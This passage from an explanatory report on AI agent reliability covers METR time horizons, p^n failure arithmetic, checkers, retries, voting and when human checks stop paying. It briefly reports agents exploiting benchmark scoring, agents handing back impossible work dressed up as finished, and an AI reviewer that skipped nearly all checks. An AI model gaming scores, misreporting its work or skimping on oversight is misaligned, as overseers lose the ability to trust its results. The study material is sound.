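The study also covers only two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each. A scaffold is the software that gives a model its tools and runs it in a loop, and changing it can greatly change an agent's results. On CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, Princeton University's *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* page lists a success rate of 33.3% for that model with the general-purpose scaffold that the reliability study used for GAIA. Princeton's *Claude Opus 4.5* page lists 77.8% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent. The team also corrected some grading errors, according to Princeton's *HAL* leaderboard, so the scaffold may not account for the whole difference. Still, a weak scaffold could plausibly make a model look less reliable too. The team acknowledges this and plans to test Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

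A more basic objection is that sufficiently capable agents will be reliable anyway. An agent that never fails is perfectly consistent, and it can truthfully report 100% confidence every time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* accepts that this holds at perfect accuracy, but replies that current agents are far from it on realistic tasks and that researchers keep devising harder ones. Until agents reach perfect accuracy, two with the same success rate can differ in ways that matter, as the steady and erratic agents do.

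Rabanser and colleagues think that, for high-stakes unsupervised work, the nature of an agent's failures stops mattering only when accuracy reaches somewhere between 99.9% and 99.999%. They doubt that agents based on language models are on track to get there. They acknowledge that extending their reliability trend in a straight line would give perfect scores within three years, but they don't expect progress to be linear.

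Their range applies to high-stakes work. The phone-case seller could tolerate a 1% error rate even if the errors were unpredictable, but the jeweller would need to know which refunds were likely to go wrong.

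## How success falls as the job gets longer

A refund takes an agent a handful of steps, but moving a shop's customer records to new software might take it hundreds. Suppose that a job has n steps, that every one of them must go right, and that the agent gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others. Its chance of completing the job is then

p^n

This is the same arithmetic as pass^k, with the steps of one job in place of repeated attempts at a single task. *From Determinism to Delegation* (Alenezi, 2026) gives the example of an agent that gets 95% of steps right and so completes a 20-step job only 36% of the time. At 99% per step, an agent completes a 70-step job about 49% of the time.

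To complete that 70-step job 99% of the time, the agent would have to get 99.986% of its steps right, which is about one error in 7,000 steps instead of one in 100. Raising its success rate from 50% to 99% therefore means cutting the error rate per step by a factor of about 70, and this factor is nearly the same for any long job.

The assumption that steps are independent is crude, though. Alenezi calls it optimistic because errors can cascade, and treats p^n as an upper limit. That is right if the agent's work gets worse as the job goes on, for example because it loses track of earlier decisions. But dependence between steps can also raise the success rate above p^n. Suppose an agent gets every step right on 99% of customer records and every step wrong on the other 1%, which are in an unusual format. It averages 99% of steps right and completes 99% of 70-step jobs. Errors scattered across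 many long jobs ruin far more of them than the same number of errors concentrated in a few, which is also why the steady agent had a higher pass^k than the erratic one.

An agent can also sometimes notice and fix a mistake, so one wrong step doesn't necessarily make the job fail. A "step" is an arbitrary unit, since opening a file and choosing a database design might each count as one.

### A constant chance of failure per minute

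Measuring a job by its length in time avoids having to count steps. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model of this kind, in which an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a job. The minutes are those a human expert would need for the work, because agents are usually much faster. Statisticians call such a failure rate a hazard. If the hazard is h per minute, the agent's chance of completing a job of t minutes is

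S(t) = e^(−ht)

This is what p^n turns into when the steps become very short and very numerous. As with a radioactive atom, there is a half-life, T, which here is the length of job that the agent completes half the time. It equals 0.693/h, so the formula can also take the form

S(t) = 0.5^(t/T)

An agent with a half-life of one hour completes half of its one-hour jobs, a quarter of its two-hour jobs and about 6% of its four-hour jobs. For someone who wants to stop checking, the other direction matters more:

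| Required success rate | Longest job, as a share of the half-life | Longest job if the half-life is one hour |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 60 minutes |
| 80% | 1/3.1 | 19 minutes |
| 90% | 1/6.6 | 9 minutes |
| 99% | 1/69 | 52 seconds |
| 99.9% | 1/693 | 5 seconds |

The model is appealing because one number describes the agent at every success rate. It is hard to tell whether agents behave this way by looking only at jobs they complete about half the time. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared exponential decay of this kind with the S-shaped curve that METR uses, on problems from a website of mathematical programming puzzles. The two curves ranked the AI models in nearly the same order and gave broadly similar job lengths at a 50% success rate, but they differ at the high success rates that unsupervised work needs.

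### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced METR's measure, the 50% time horizon. An AI model's 50% time horizon is how long people typically take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

METR uses a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can score. *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, has 228 of them. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that there are typically about four human attempts per task, and that METR relies on an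 expert's estimate for 29% of the tasks because it has no usable timings for them.

Next the agent attempts every task several times, and reviewers look for runs in which it won points by exploiting the scoring. METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, and p/(1 − p) is the odds. A higher α means a more capable agent. β sets how quickly the odds fall as tasks get longer, with each doubling of t dividing them by e^β. The 50% and 80% horizons are the values of t at which p is 50% and 80%.

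METR found that GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*. Those two figures determine the whole curve of success rate against task length. The odds of success are 4 to 1 for a 25-minute task and shrink by a factor of about 1.76 each time the length doubles, so the success rate is 69% at 50 minutes and 56% at 100.

A time horizon measures task difficulty, though people often take it to be the length of time an agent can work alone. An agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in a fraction of that time. A horizon also doesn't measure how many refunds an agent can process before it makes a mistake. METR counts 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times.

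The task lengths also reflect how long the work takes someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, because METR times people with little background knowledge of it. A job that takes an experienced clerk ten minutes might take a newcomer an hour, and the hour is the figure to compare with the horizon.

Horizons also vary greatly between kinds of work. When METR applied the method beyond software, it found similar horizons for mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which the agent operates a computer by looking at the screen. A business whose agent clicks through web pages can't rely on the horizon measured for software.

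### How fast the horizon has grown

In METR's first data, the leading models' 50% horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Growth has since been faster. On the 228-task version, METR estimates a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

Part of that speed-up comes from the choice of tasks. On the earlier set of 170 tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The new set raised GPT-5's 50% horizon from 138 to 214 minutes and cut the horizon of one version of GPT-4 by more than half, although neither model had changed. Most of the revised estimates fall within the original margins of error, which are wide.

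By early 2026 the tasks were nearly too short to measure the leading models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

In November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". It includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, though models remain weaker on tasks that call for judgement.

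### From 50% to 99%

Few people would stop checking an agent that fails half the time. METR warns that not every task shorter than the 50% horizon should be delegated, because some work is worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, so anyone who wants one has to extrapolate from the 50% and 80% figures.

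Under a constant hazard, the 99% horizon is 1/69 as long as the 50% horizon. If both horizons grow at the same pace, agents will need 6.1 doublings to go from 50% to 99% success on jobs of a given length. That will take about 18 months if the horizons double every 89 days and about 26 months if they double every 131 days.

The logistic curve gives a different result. The log-odds of success are 0 at a 50% success rate, 1.39 at 80% and 4.60 at 99%. Since 4.60 is 3.3 times 1.39, the 99% horizon is 3.3 times as many halvings below the 50% horizon as the 80% horizon is. GPT-5's horizon falls from 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% to 25 minutes at 80%, which is 2.5 halvings, so its 99% horizon is 8.1 halvings below its 50% horizon. At the same rates of growth, the delay would be two to three years.

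The table shows the results of both methods for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The Opus 4.6 results use METR's first estimates, from February 2026. METR soon corrected an error in its fitting, which is probably why Cotra's later figure is lower.

| | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon, from METR | 2 h 17 min | 14 h 30 min |
| 80% horizon, from METR | 25 min | 1 h 3 min |
| 80% horizon predicted by constant hazard | 44 min | 4 h 40 min |
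| 99% horizon predicted by constant hazard | 2 min | 13 min |
| 99% horizon predicted by the logistic curve | 29 s | 9 s |

Neither method works well here. Constant hazard predicts much longer 80% horizons than METR found, more than four times as long for Opus 4.6. The logistic curve implausibly implies that Opus 4.6 has a shorter 99% horizon than GPT-5, even though its 50% and 80% horizons are longer. Some of this may be because the two models' figures come from different versions of the task set, but the bigger problem is that the calculation magnifies errors. If Opus 4.6's 80% horizon had been twice as long and its 50% horizon the same, its estimated 99% horizon would have been ten times as long.

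The constant-hazard assumption probably fails because tasks of the same length differ so much in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian looked at repeated runs by the same model on the same task. In 83% of these sets of runs, the model either always succeeded or always failed. If task length alone determined its chance of success, the figure should have been about 60%. So a model fails some short tasks nearly every time and solves some long ones nearly every time, and its average success rate falls more gradually with length than it would under a constant hazard.

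The 99% horizon therefore depends heavily on how common hard short tasks are. If a company can send those to a person, as the shop could with the steady agent's bad requests, it can let the agent do longer jobs unsupervised than the average curve suggests.

Under both methods, each further tenfold cut in failures takes about the same number of doublings as the one before. Going from 99% to 99.9% success, or from 99.9% to 99.99%, takes another 3.3 doublings under constant hazard and about 4.1 on GPT-5's logistic curve. Rabanser and colleagues likewise expect each tenfold cut to be about as hard as the last. At recent rates of growth, each cut would take between 10 and 18 months.

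### What the statistical criticism changes

METR has pointed out a weakness in its own 80% figures. Its curve has only two parameters, so it can't fit easy and hard tasks separately. If a new model does better on very long tasks, the whole curve flattens, and the 80% horizon can fall even though the model is no worse at short tasks. This may help explain the odd result for Opus 4.6. METR recommends a more flexible curve, called a spline, to anyone with enough tasks to fit one.

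Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, fitted such a curve to METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. They kept the rule that longer tasks are never easier on average but estimated from the data how fast difficulty rises with length. Difficulty rises fairly steadily over most of the range but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. So extending a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's chart shows both as the same tenfold gain. When they held back groups of tasks and predicted the results, the flexible curve did better than the logistic one on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

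GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes falls inside this flat stretch, and extrapolating from there to 99% means crossing nearly all of it. The 29-second estimate for the 99% horizon assumes that halving a task's length always improves the odds of success by the same factor, which is wrong between 2 and 30 minutes. A manager who moves an agent from 20-minute jobs to 5-minute jobs shouldn't expect many fewer failures.

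METR expects the 99% horizon to keep pace with the 50% horizon, because the 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends. Nguyen and Fithian's analysis adds some support. On 11 of their 12 measures, a curve with the same slope for every model predicts results better than METR's separate slopes, which suggests that much of the apparent difference in slope between models such as GPT-5 and Opus 4.6 is noise. With a shared slope, the 99% horizon is the same fraction of the 50% horizon for every model, so the two grow at the same rate. But this assumes a shared slope, and only results at high success rates could show whether that assumption holds there.

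Errors in the human timings matter less than the choice between the two curves, which changes Opus 4.6's 99% horizon by a factor of almost 90. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons to account for failed human attempts, tasks that few people had tried, and tasks whose times METR had to estimate. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons moved more. Accounting for failed attempts made them 28% to 47% longer, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that size would put GPT-5's 99% horizon under constant hazard between about 50 seconds and nearly 5 minutes.

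The trend itself could be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, because it would then have underestimated how long those tasks take an ordinary professional. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this. The time estimates for the longest tasks are the least certain in any case, since METR had human timings for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

*How to game the METR plot* objects that the horizons are based on very few tasks. The original set had only 14 tasks lasting one to four hours, the range that contained the best models' horizons for most of 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, but its 50% horizon was 59 minutes because it failed all of the roughly six tasks in the next band. This is a good reason to ignore small differences between models' horizons.

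The same critic suspected that the logistic curve was producing the exponential trend. In the replies, a METR employee refitted the data with a straight line, and another commenter estimated success rates using only tasks of similar length. Both still found exponential growth, and the critic accepted that the choice of curve probably didn't matter for the trend. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend either.

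So there is strong evidence that the 50% horizon on software tasks is growing rapidly, but the estimate for any single model could easily be off by a factor of two. The 99% horizon is almost certainly far shorter than the 50% horizon, but we don't know whether it is minutes or seconds. The critic's other objection also stands. METR's tasks resemble the ones AI companies train their models on, so the trend may not carry over to other work.

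### Horizons on companies' own work

Data from inside AI companies suggest that METR's 80% horizon carries over poorly to the companies' own research work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates of that horizon with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their models perform in such work. For the same models, the METR-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. By Naam's numbers, the 80% horizon is about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

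The benchmark figures in this comparison are uncertain because Naam did not have METR measurements for these models and inferred them from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Even so, an error of 33 times would be surprisingly large.

Naam also responds to the objection that some of the companies' tasks may be impossible. Impossible tasks could distort the comparison considerably. Suppose that 15% of the requests an agent receives are impossible, whatever their length. To succeed on 80% of all requests, the agent would have to complete 94% of the possible ones. It would have no 99% horizon, since even a perfect agent would succeed only 85% of the time. How much this matters to a company depends on what the agent does with an impossible request. If it reports that it can't do the job, the company loses a little time, but if it delivers something that looks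 finished, somebody has to find the mistake.

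## Raising reliability with checks, retries and requests for help

The success rates so far describe an agent working alone. A company can add a checker that examines each result before it takes effect, let the agent try again when a result fails the check, and have a person take over the cases the agent can't handle. The customer cares about how often the whole system gets the job right. That can be far more often than the agent does alone, but it depends heavily on the checker.

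### What a checker adds

Say an agent gets a job right with probability p, and a checker accepts correct work with probability a and wrong work with probability b. The share of accepted work that is correct is then

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

The checker can be a program, another AI model or a person. If a shop's agent gets 700 out of 1,000 refunds right, a checker that accepts 95% of correct refunds and 10% of wrong ones will let through 665 correct refunds and 30 wrong ones, so 95.7% of the refunds it accepts are correct. It will also hold back 305 refunds, 35 of which were correct.

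If the shop cuts b to 0.01, the checker lets through only three wrong refunds and the share rises to 99.6%. If it instead leaves b at 0.1 and raises a to 1, so that the checker never rejects a correct refund, the share rises only to 95.9%. Writing the formula as odds shows why false acceptances set the limit:

odds that accepted work is correct = p/(1 − p) × a/b

Since a can't exceed 1, a checker that already accepts most correct work can improve these odds only by lowering b. For 99.9% of accepted refunds to be correct, it would have to reject all but about one in 450 wrong refunds.

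False rejections are also easier to notice. *VerifierBench* (2026) tested checking programs that AI models had written for agents' tasks. In one batch of 222, around a third rejected everything, and these accounted for more than 93% of the false rejections. A company would spot such a checker on its first day, because no work would get through. But a checker that lets through one wrong refund in ten looks much like one that lets through one in a hundred, until someone reviews the refunds it accepted.

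The value of b also depends on the agent being checked. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, compared 17 models on short programming problems, using the standard tests as the checker and a more thorough set to determine which programs worked. The standard tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. Better models seem to make mistakes that are harder to catch. But they also make fewer mistakes, and Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found that a stronger model's accepted programs were still more likely to be correct. Even so, a company that measured b with its old agent can't assume the figure holds for a new one.

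### Retrying rejected work

The shop could send the 305 rejected refunds to a clerk, or it could have the agent try again. If every attempt has the same independent chance of being right, the chance of delivering a correct result within N attempts is

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

where s = pa + (1 − p)b is the share of attempts that the checker accepts. As Iyengar points out, more attempts push the second factor towards 1 but leave the first unchanged. Retries therefore let the system finish more of the work without making the accepted work any more accurate. Stroebl and colleagues give one exception, which is a program that checks mathematical proofs. It never accepts an invalid proof, so b is zero and the only price of retrying is computation.

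Real agents do worse than this formula suggests, because an agent is more likely than usual to fail a job it has just failed. The table compares the erratic agent from earlier with the steady one, which always fails on the same refunds. Both now have a 70% success rate. The checker still has a = 0.95 and b = 0.1, and it judges each attempt independently.

| Attempts allowed | Erratic agent: refunds accepted per 1,000 | Share correct | Steady agent: refunds accepted per 1,000 | Share correct |
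|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 665 correct, 30 wrong | 95.7% | 665 correct, 30 wrong | 95.7% |
| 3 | 930 correct, 42 wrong | 95.7% | 700 correct, 81 wrong | 89.6% |
| 10 | 957 correct, 43 wrong | 95.7% | 700 correct, 195 wrong | 78.2% |

By the third attempt, nearly all the refunds the steady agent still has to retry are ones it can't do. That attempt adds about 26 accepted refunds, and 24 of them are wrong. (If the agent made the same mistake each time and the checker always gave the same verdict on it, retrying wouldn't change the outcome.) So retries suit the erratic agent, which was harder to delegate to.

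*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) provides evidence of this effect in mathematics. Human experts re-marked answers that an automatic checker had accepted, and the share of wrong ones rose with the number of attempts the model had needed. Stroebl and colleagues assigned a penalty to each wrong program and found that the best number of attempts was often five or fewer, even if computation was free. It could be zero for weak models when the penalty was high.

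A retry is also harmless only if the failed attempt hasn't taken effect. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that when current software returns an agent to an earlier point, the agent can repeat actions it has already completed, including payments. A shop should therefore check a refund before sending the money, because a retry after that may pay the customer twice.

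### Voting and shared mistakes

Voting runs the agent several times and keeps the most common result, so it needs no separate checker. If each run has an independent 80% chance of being right and there is only one possible wrong answer, the majority is right 89.6% of the time with three runs and 98.0% with nine.

Runs of the same model are far from independent, though. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) reports correlations between 0.53 and 0.97 for repeated answers from one model. It also gives a formula for how many independent votes N correlated ones are worth:

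N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation. At 0.53, ten votes are worth 1.7 independent ones, and at 0.97 they are worth barely more than one.

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on whether factual claims, maths solutions, programs and answers to trick questions were right. Taking the majority of three votes from the same model brought almost no improvement. Mixing models from different families helped more, but their errors still had a correlation of about 0.6. In the simplest version of Li and Hai's model, this leaves a minimum error rate however many members vote:

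Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and p is each member's chance of being right. With p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.6, even a committee of unlimited size would be wrong about 14% of the time, compared with 20% for one member.

Changing how many approvals the committee needed helped more. A simple majority is too lenient when false acceptances are very harmful. Choosing the number of approvals according to how harmful each kind of error is cut expected losses by about 13%, and also accounting for shared errors increased the reduction to about 16%.

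An AI model that checks an agent's work can also share its blind spots, so the checker's b is highest on the mistakes the agent tends to make. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had 37 models solve problems and check solutions. Checking helped least when a model checked its own work and most when the checker came from a different model family. *Verification Mirage* (2026) found that six models answering questions about medical images all accepted their own wrong answers more readily than those of other models.

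Buying the checker from another developer is a sensible precaution, but the two models can still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on one set of questions, compared with 33% expected by chance. The overlap was greater for more accurate models. In *Bank-World*, Gemini and Grok got the partners' payments wrong in the same way, so a bank that compared their answers would have taken the agreement as confirmation.

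Repeating a check has similar limits. If the shop's checker gave independent verdicts, requiring it to accept a refund twice would cut b from 0.1 to 0.01. But *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) shows mathematically that repeated checks may not keep reducing errors this way if some wrong results are more convincing than others. In Iyengar's data, a third of 11,015 wrong maths answers got past at least six of eight AI judges. Using the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single verdict raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%. But on difficult science questions, the same change cut that share by a quarter, so a company has to test repeated checks on its own work.

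A check is more likely to catch an agent's mistakes if it works differently from the agent. For example, the rule that a refund can't exceed the price of the order takes almost no computation, catches every refund above that limit, and doesn't share a language model's weaknesses. But it doesn't check whether the customer was entitled to a refund. Most work probably has quick, accurate tests for some mistakes and none for others.

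### Splitting work into small steps

On a long job, the system can check each step before the agent starts the next one. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested models without such checks in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a table that listed a number for each word, then named words one at a time and asked for a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and most models were almost always right on the first step. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake.

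Part of the reason was that mistakes led to more mistakes. When researchers replaced more of a model's earlier answers with wrong ones, its later answers became less accurate. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem. In a separate test of reasoning models, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers in one turn with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude Sonnet 4 could add up 432. By the p^n arithmetic, that means roughly one error in 9,800 steps for GPT-5 and one in 1,900 for Sonnet 4. Both models are now more than a year old.

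An error rate of one in 9,800 steps would ruin a job with a million steps. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that used GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model, to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. The system made a separate request to the model for every move and showed it only the strategy, the current position and the previous move, so earlier confusion could not build up. It discarded any answer that was too long or in the wrong format, and kept asking until one answer was three votes ahead of every other.

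If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, a step comes out right with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

where k is the lead an answer needs to win. Suppose the model makes one error in 1,000 steps. With k = 3, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion steps, and the whole job has a 99.9% chance of success. With k = 2 the chance is about 35%, and without voting it is practically zero. The lead has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so longer jobs don't need many more votes per step. In the actual run, the system made no errors.

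Few jobs suit voting as well as this one. The researchers supplied the strategy, and each step had one right answer, so a program could count votes by looking for exact matches. The model's errors also rarely coincided. When the team ran it twice on 10,000 randomly chosen moves, it got no move wrong both times.

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tried similar voting on a different puzzle, swapping two rows of checkers. On a few moves, the model o4-mini was wrong more than half the time, so the vote settled on the wrong answer. The system completed a 168-move version in only 16% of runs. A single hard step can therefore make a job fail, even one much shorter than the million-step jobs that can be manageable when the model is usually right on every step.

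Their own method samples several answers for each move and accepts the move if they all agree. If they disagree, the model works out the next eight moves from both the current position and the one before, then decides what to do by a vote among these longer attempts. This raised the success rate on the 168-move puzzle to 56%, but it can't catch a mistake that all the first answers share. A second model might help with those mistakes, because different models mostly had trouble with different moves. This is more hopeful than what Kim and colleagues found for multiple-choice questions.

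*LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) applies the idea to ordinary agent work by having the system audit each step separately. Results from *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) give a rough idea of what this could achieve. Agents carry out its tasks by typing commands into a computer, and each task has six segments. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed about 88% of the segments it reached and completed all six in 47% of runs. For GLM-5.3-Flash, the figures were 74% and 16%.

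If all these failures were random, running the shop's checker after each segment, with unlimited retries, would raise the two success rates to about 92% and 80%. Checking and retrying only the finished job would give 89% and 64%, so the weaker model gains much more from early checks. The real gains would be smaller, because on 29 of the 90 tasks that all six models in the study attempted, every attempt failed.

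Early checks also make sense because errors tend to start early. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents and found that the original error typically came 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An AI model did the labelling, and the study covers only failed runs, so it can't show how often agents catch their mistakes. It still suggests that a separate checker reading the record partway through would have had evidence of the error to find.

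An agent that notices an error may still need outside feedback to recover from it. According to *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), coding agents often overlook their own mistakes but recover because feedback from the software environment exposes them. Agents that operate a computer notice that something has gone wrong but stay stuck without such feedback.

### Asking a person for help

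An agent can also act only when it is confident and refer everything else to a person. The shop sets the confidence cut-off, and a higher one means fewer errors but more work for the clerks. How many errors this prevents for a given amount of extra work depends on discrimination, the agent's ability to tell its successes from its failures. The table shows three invented agents that each get 800 of 1,000 refunds right, including one whose confidence ratings are random (a discrimination score of 0.5).

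| Share of refunds the agent handles | Error rate in that share, discrimination 0.5 | Discrimination 0.65 | Discrimination 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 90% | 20% | 17.8% | 13.9% |
| 70% | 20% | 15.0% | 3.6% |
| 50% | 20% | 12.0% | 1.0% |

The middle agent is the realistic one, since Gemini 3.1 Pro had about the same discrimination and success rate in the Princeton tests. A shop with such an agent could send half its refunds to clerks and still get 12% of the other half wrong. With a discrimination of 0.90, sending the same share to clerks would cut that error rate to 1%.

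Calibration matters less here, because the shop can correct for errors in it. If the third agent reports 99% confidence in refunds that it gets right only 90% of the time, the shop can see this in past results and raise the cut-off. But no cut-off can make up for poor discrimination. Calibration matters more if the shop has no past results, or if the agent has to decide for itself whether a case is worth a clerk's time.

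A separate AI model can provide the confidence score. Iyengar analysed a coding agent that used one to score its proposed software fixes. Those scores had a discrimination of 0.79, higher than any of the Princeton figures given earlier, although the tasks were different. But when the system made one attempt at each problem and submitted only fixes that scored at least 0.5, it solved 25.1% of the problems, down from 32.5%, because it withheld some correct fixes. Iyengar counts every withheld fix as a failure. That is reasonable if nobody else is going to do the job, but it understates the value of the cut-off to a company whose engineers take over when a fix is withheld.

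Disagreement between repeated runs can also signal that an agent should ask for help, just as it triggers the extra work in Pushkin and Abbé's method. This works well for an erratic agent but misses mistakes that an agent repeats on every run, because those runs agree.

Sending doubtful cases to a second AI model instead of a person would be cheaper but may achieve little. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared a specialised judging model with general language models and found only small gains from passing cases from one to the other. The language models repeated nearly all of the specialised model's confident errors. A clerk is more likely to add new information, especially if they can phone the customer or look at the returned goods.

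In some recent tests, such as the Thinkingbox tasks from Li and colleagues, the right response may be to ask a question, refuse an ineligible request or escalate it, and an agent that goes ahead anyway can fail the task. Each Thinkingbox run gets a single verdict on everything the agent did, so the published success rates don't measure how often agents failed to ask for help or asked unnecessarily. A shop can measure both by running its agent on old refund requests with known correct outcomes, then recording the share handled and the error rate at each cut-off.

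## What success rate makes it worth dropping supervision

A shop that knows its agent's error rate still has to decide whether checking each refund is worth the money. Suppose the agent succeeds with probability p and each failure costs L. A check costs c and catches a share d of failures. Without checks, the shop loses (1 − p)L per refund on average. With checks, it pays c and still loses (1 − p)(1 − d)L through the failures its clerks miss. Dropping the checks is cheaper when

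(1 − p)L < c + (1 − p)(1 − d)L

and solving for p gives

p > 1 − c/(dL)

The right-hand side is the break-even success rate. (If it costs money to put a caught failure right, L should be the loss minus that cost, because catching the failure saves only the difference.)

Suppose an agent issues refunds for a shop. A wrong refund costs $200, a check takes $4 of a clerk's time, and clerks catch 80% of failures. Checking then breaks even at a success rate of 97.5%. If the agent gets 97% of refunds right, failures in 1,000 refunds cost the shop $6,000 without checks. With checks, the total is $5,200: $4,000 for the clerks and $1,200 for the six failures they miss. At 98%, the totals are $4,000 without checks and $4,800 with them, so the shop should stop checking. If the agent pays suppliers, a wrong payment might cost $100,000 and a thorough check $50. With the same catch rate, the break-even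 success rate is 99.94%, or one failure in 1,600 payments.

According to Michel Baudin's blog (2017), the quality expert W. Edwards Deming proposed this rule for factories in 1986, without the d. A factory should inspect every incoming part if the share of defective parts exceeds the cost of inspecting one divided by the cost of accepting a bad one. Otherwise it should inspect none. Partial inspection is never the best choice under this rule, because if inspecting one part is worth the cost, so is inspecting the next.

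The answer changes if unreviewed errors feed into later work and make it worse. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds this effect to the calculation. When the expected harm from an unreviewed action is about a third of the cost of reviewing it, the cheapest policy is to leave 78% of actions unreviewed. When the harm is 80% of the review cost, the cheapest policy leaves only 8% unreviewed. Deming's rule would have no reviews in either case.

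A company can also choose how thoroughly to check. If a clerk can catch half of all wrong refunds with a $1 glance, the glance breaks even at a 99% success rate. So when the agent reaches 98%, the shop should drop the $4 check but keep glancing. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a reviewer who chooses how many minutes to spend checking. In one example, an error takes five minutes to find on average and ten hours to undo if it gets out, and checking isn't worth the time once the error rate falls below 0.85%. If the AI's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, the reviewer's best checking time drops from about 12 minutes to under one, but 0.85% of the work goes out wrong in both cases. Until the AI is good enough to leave unchecked, improving it saves review time but doesn't make the finished work more accurate.

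### Using the right success rate

The p in the formula is the raw success rate, before anyone corrects the agent's work. If an agent gets 92% of refunds right and clerks catch 80% of its failures, the corrected success rate is 98.4%. A shop that mistook the corrected rate for the agent's own would drop the checks, and its wrong refunds would rise from 1.6% to 8%. *Minimal Oversight* (Azevedo, 2026) calls this problem masking.

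Lijo's experiment with AI reviewers shows how a wrong estimate of p can lead to too little checking. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed short financial briefs and could look up each of nine figures. Its instructions counted a lookup as three minutes and an escaped error as ten hours, so checking every figure was worthwhile when more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error. When the model had the true error rate, it mostly followed this rule. But when Lijo told it that 3% of briefs contained an error and the true rate was 30%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews. Errors got through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. By the times given in the instructions, the model saved an average of 21 minutes of checking per brief but caused 135 minutes of losses.

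A principal who is unsure about p should lean towards checking. In the $200 example, an unnecessary check wastes at most $4, while not checking an agent that succeeds 80% of the time costs an extra $28 per refund.

### Comparing an agent with a person

The alternative to an unsupervised agent may be a person doing the job. If the person costs w per job and gets a share q of jobs wrong, the average cost is w + qL. An agent that costs a per job has an average cost of a + (1 − p)L, so it is cheaper when

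p > 1 − q − (w − a)/L

The table applies both formulas to three invented jobs, with d at 80% throughout.

| | Phone-case refund | Larger refund | Supplier payment |
|---|---|---|---|
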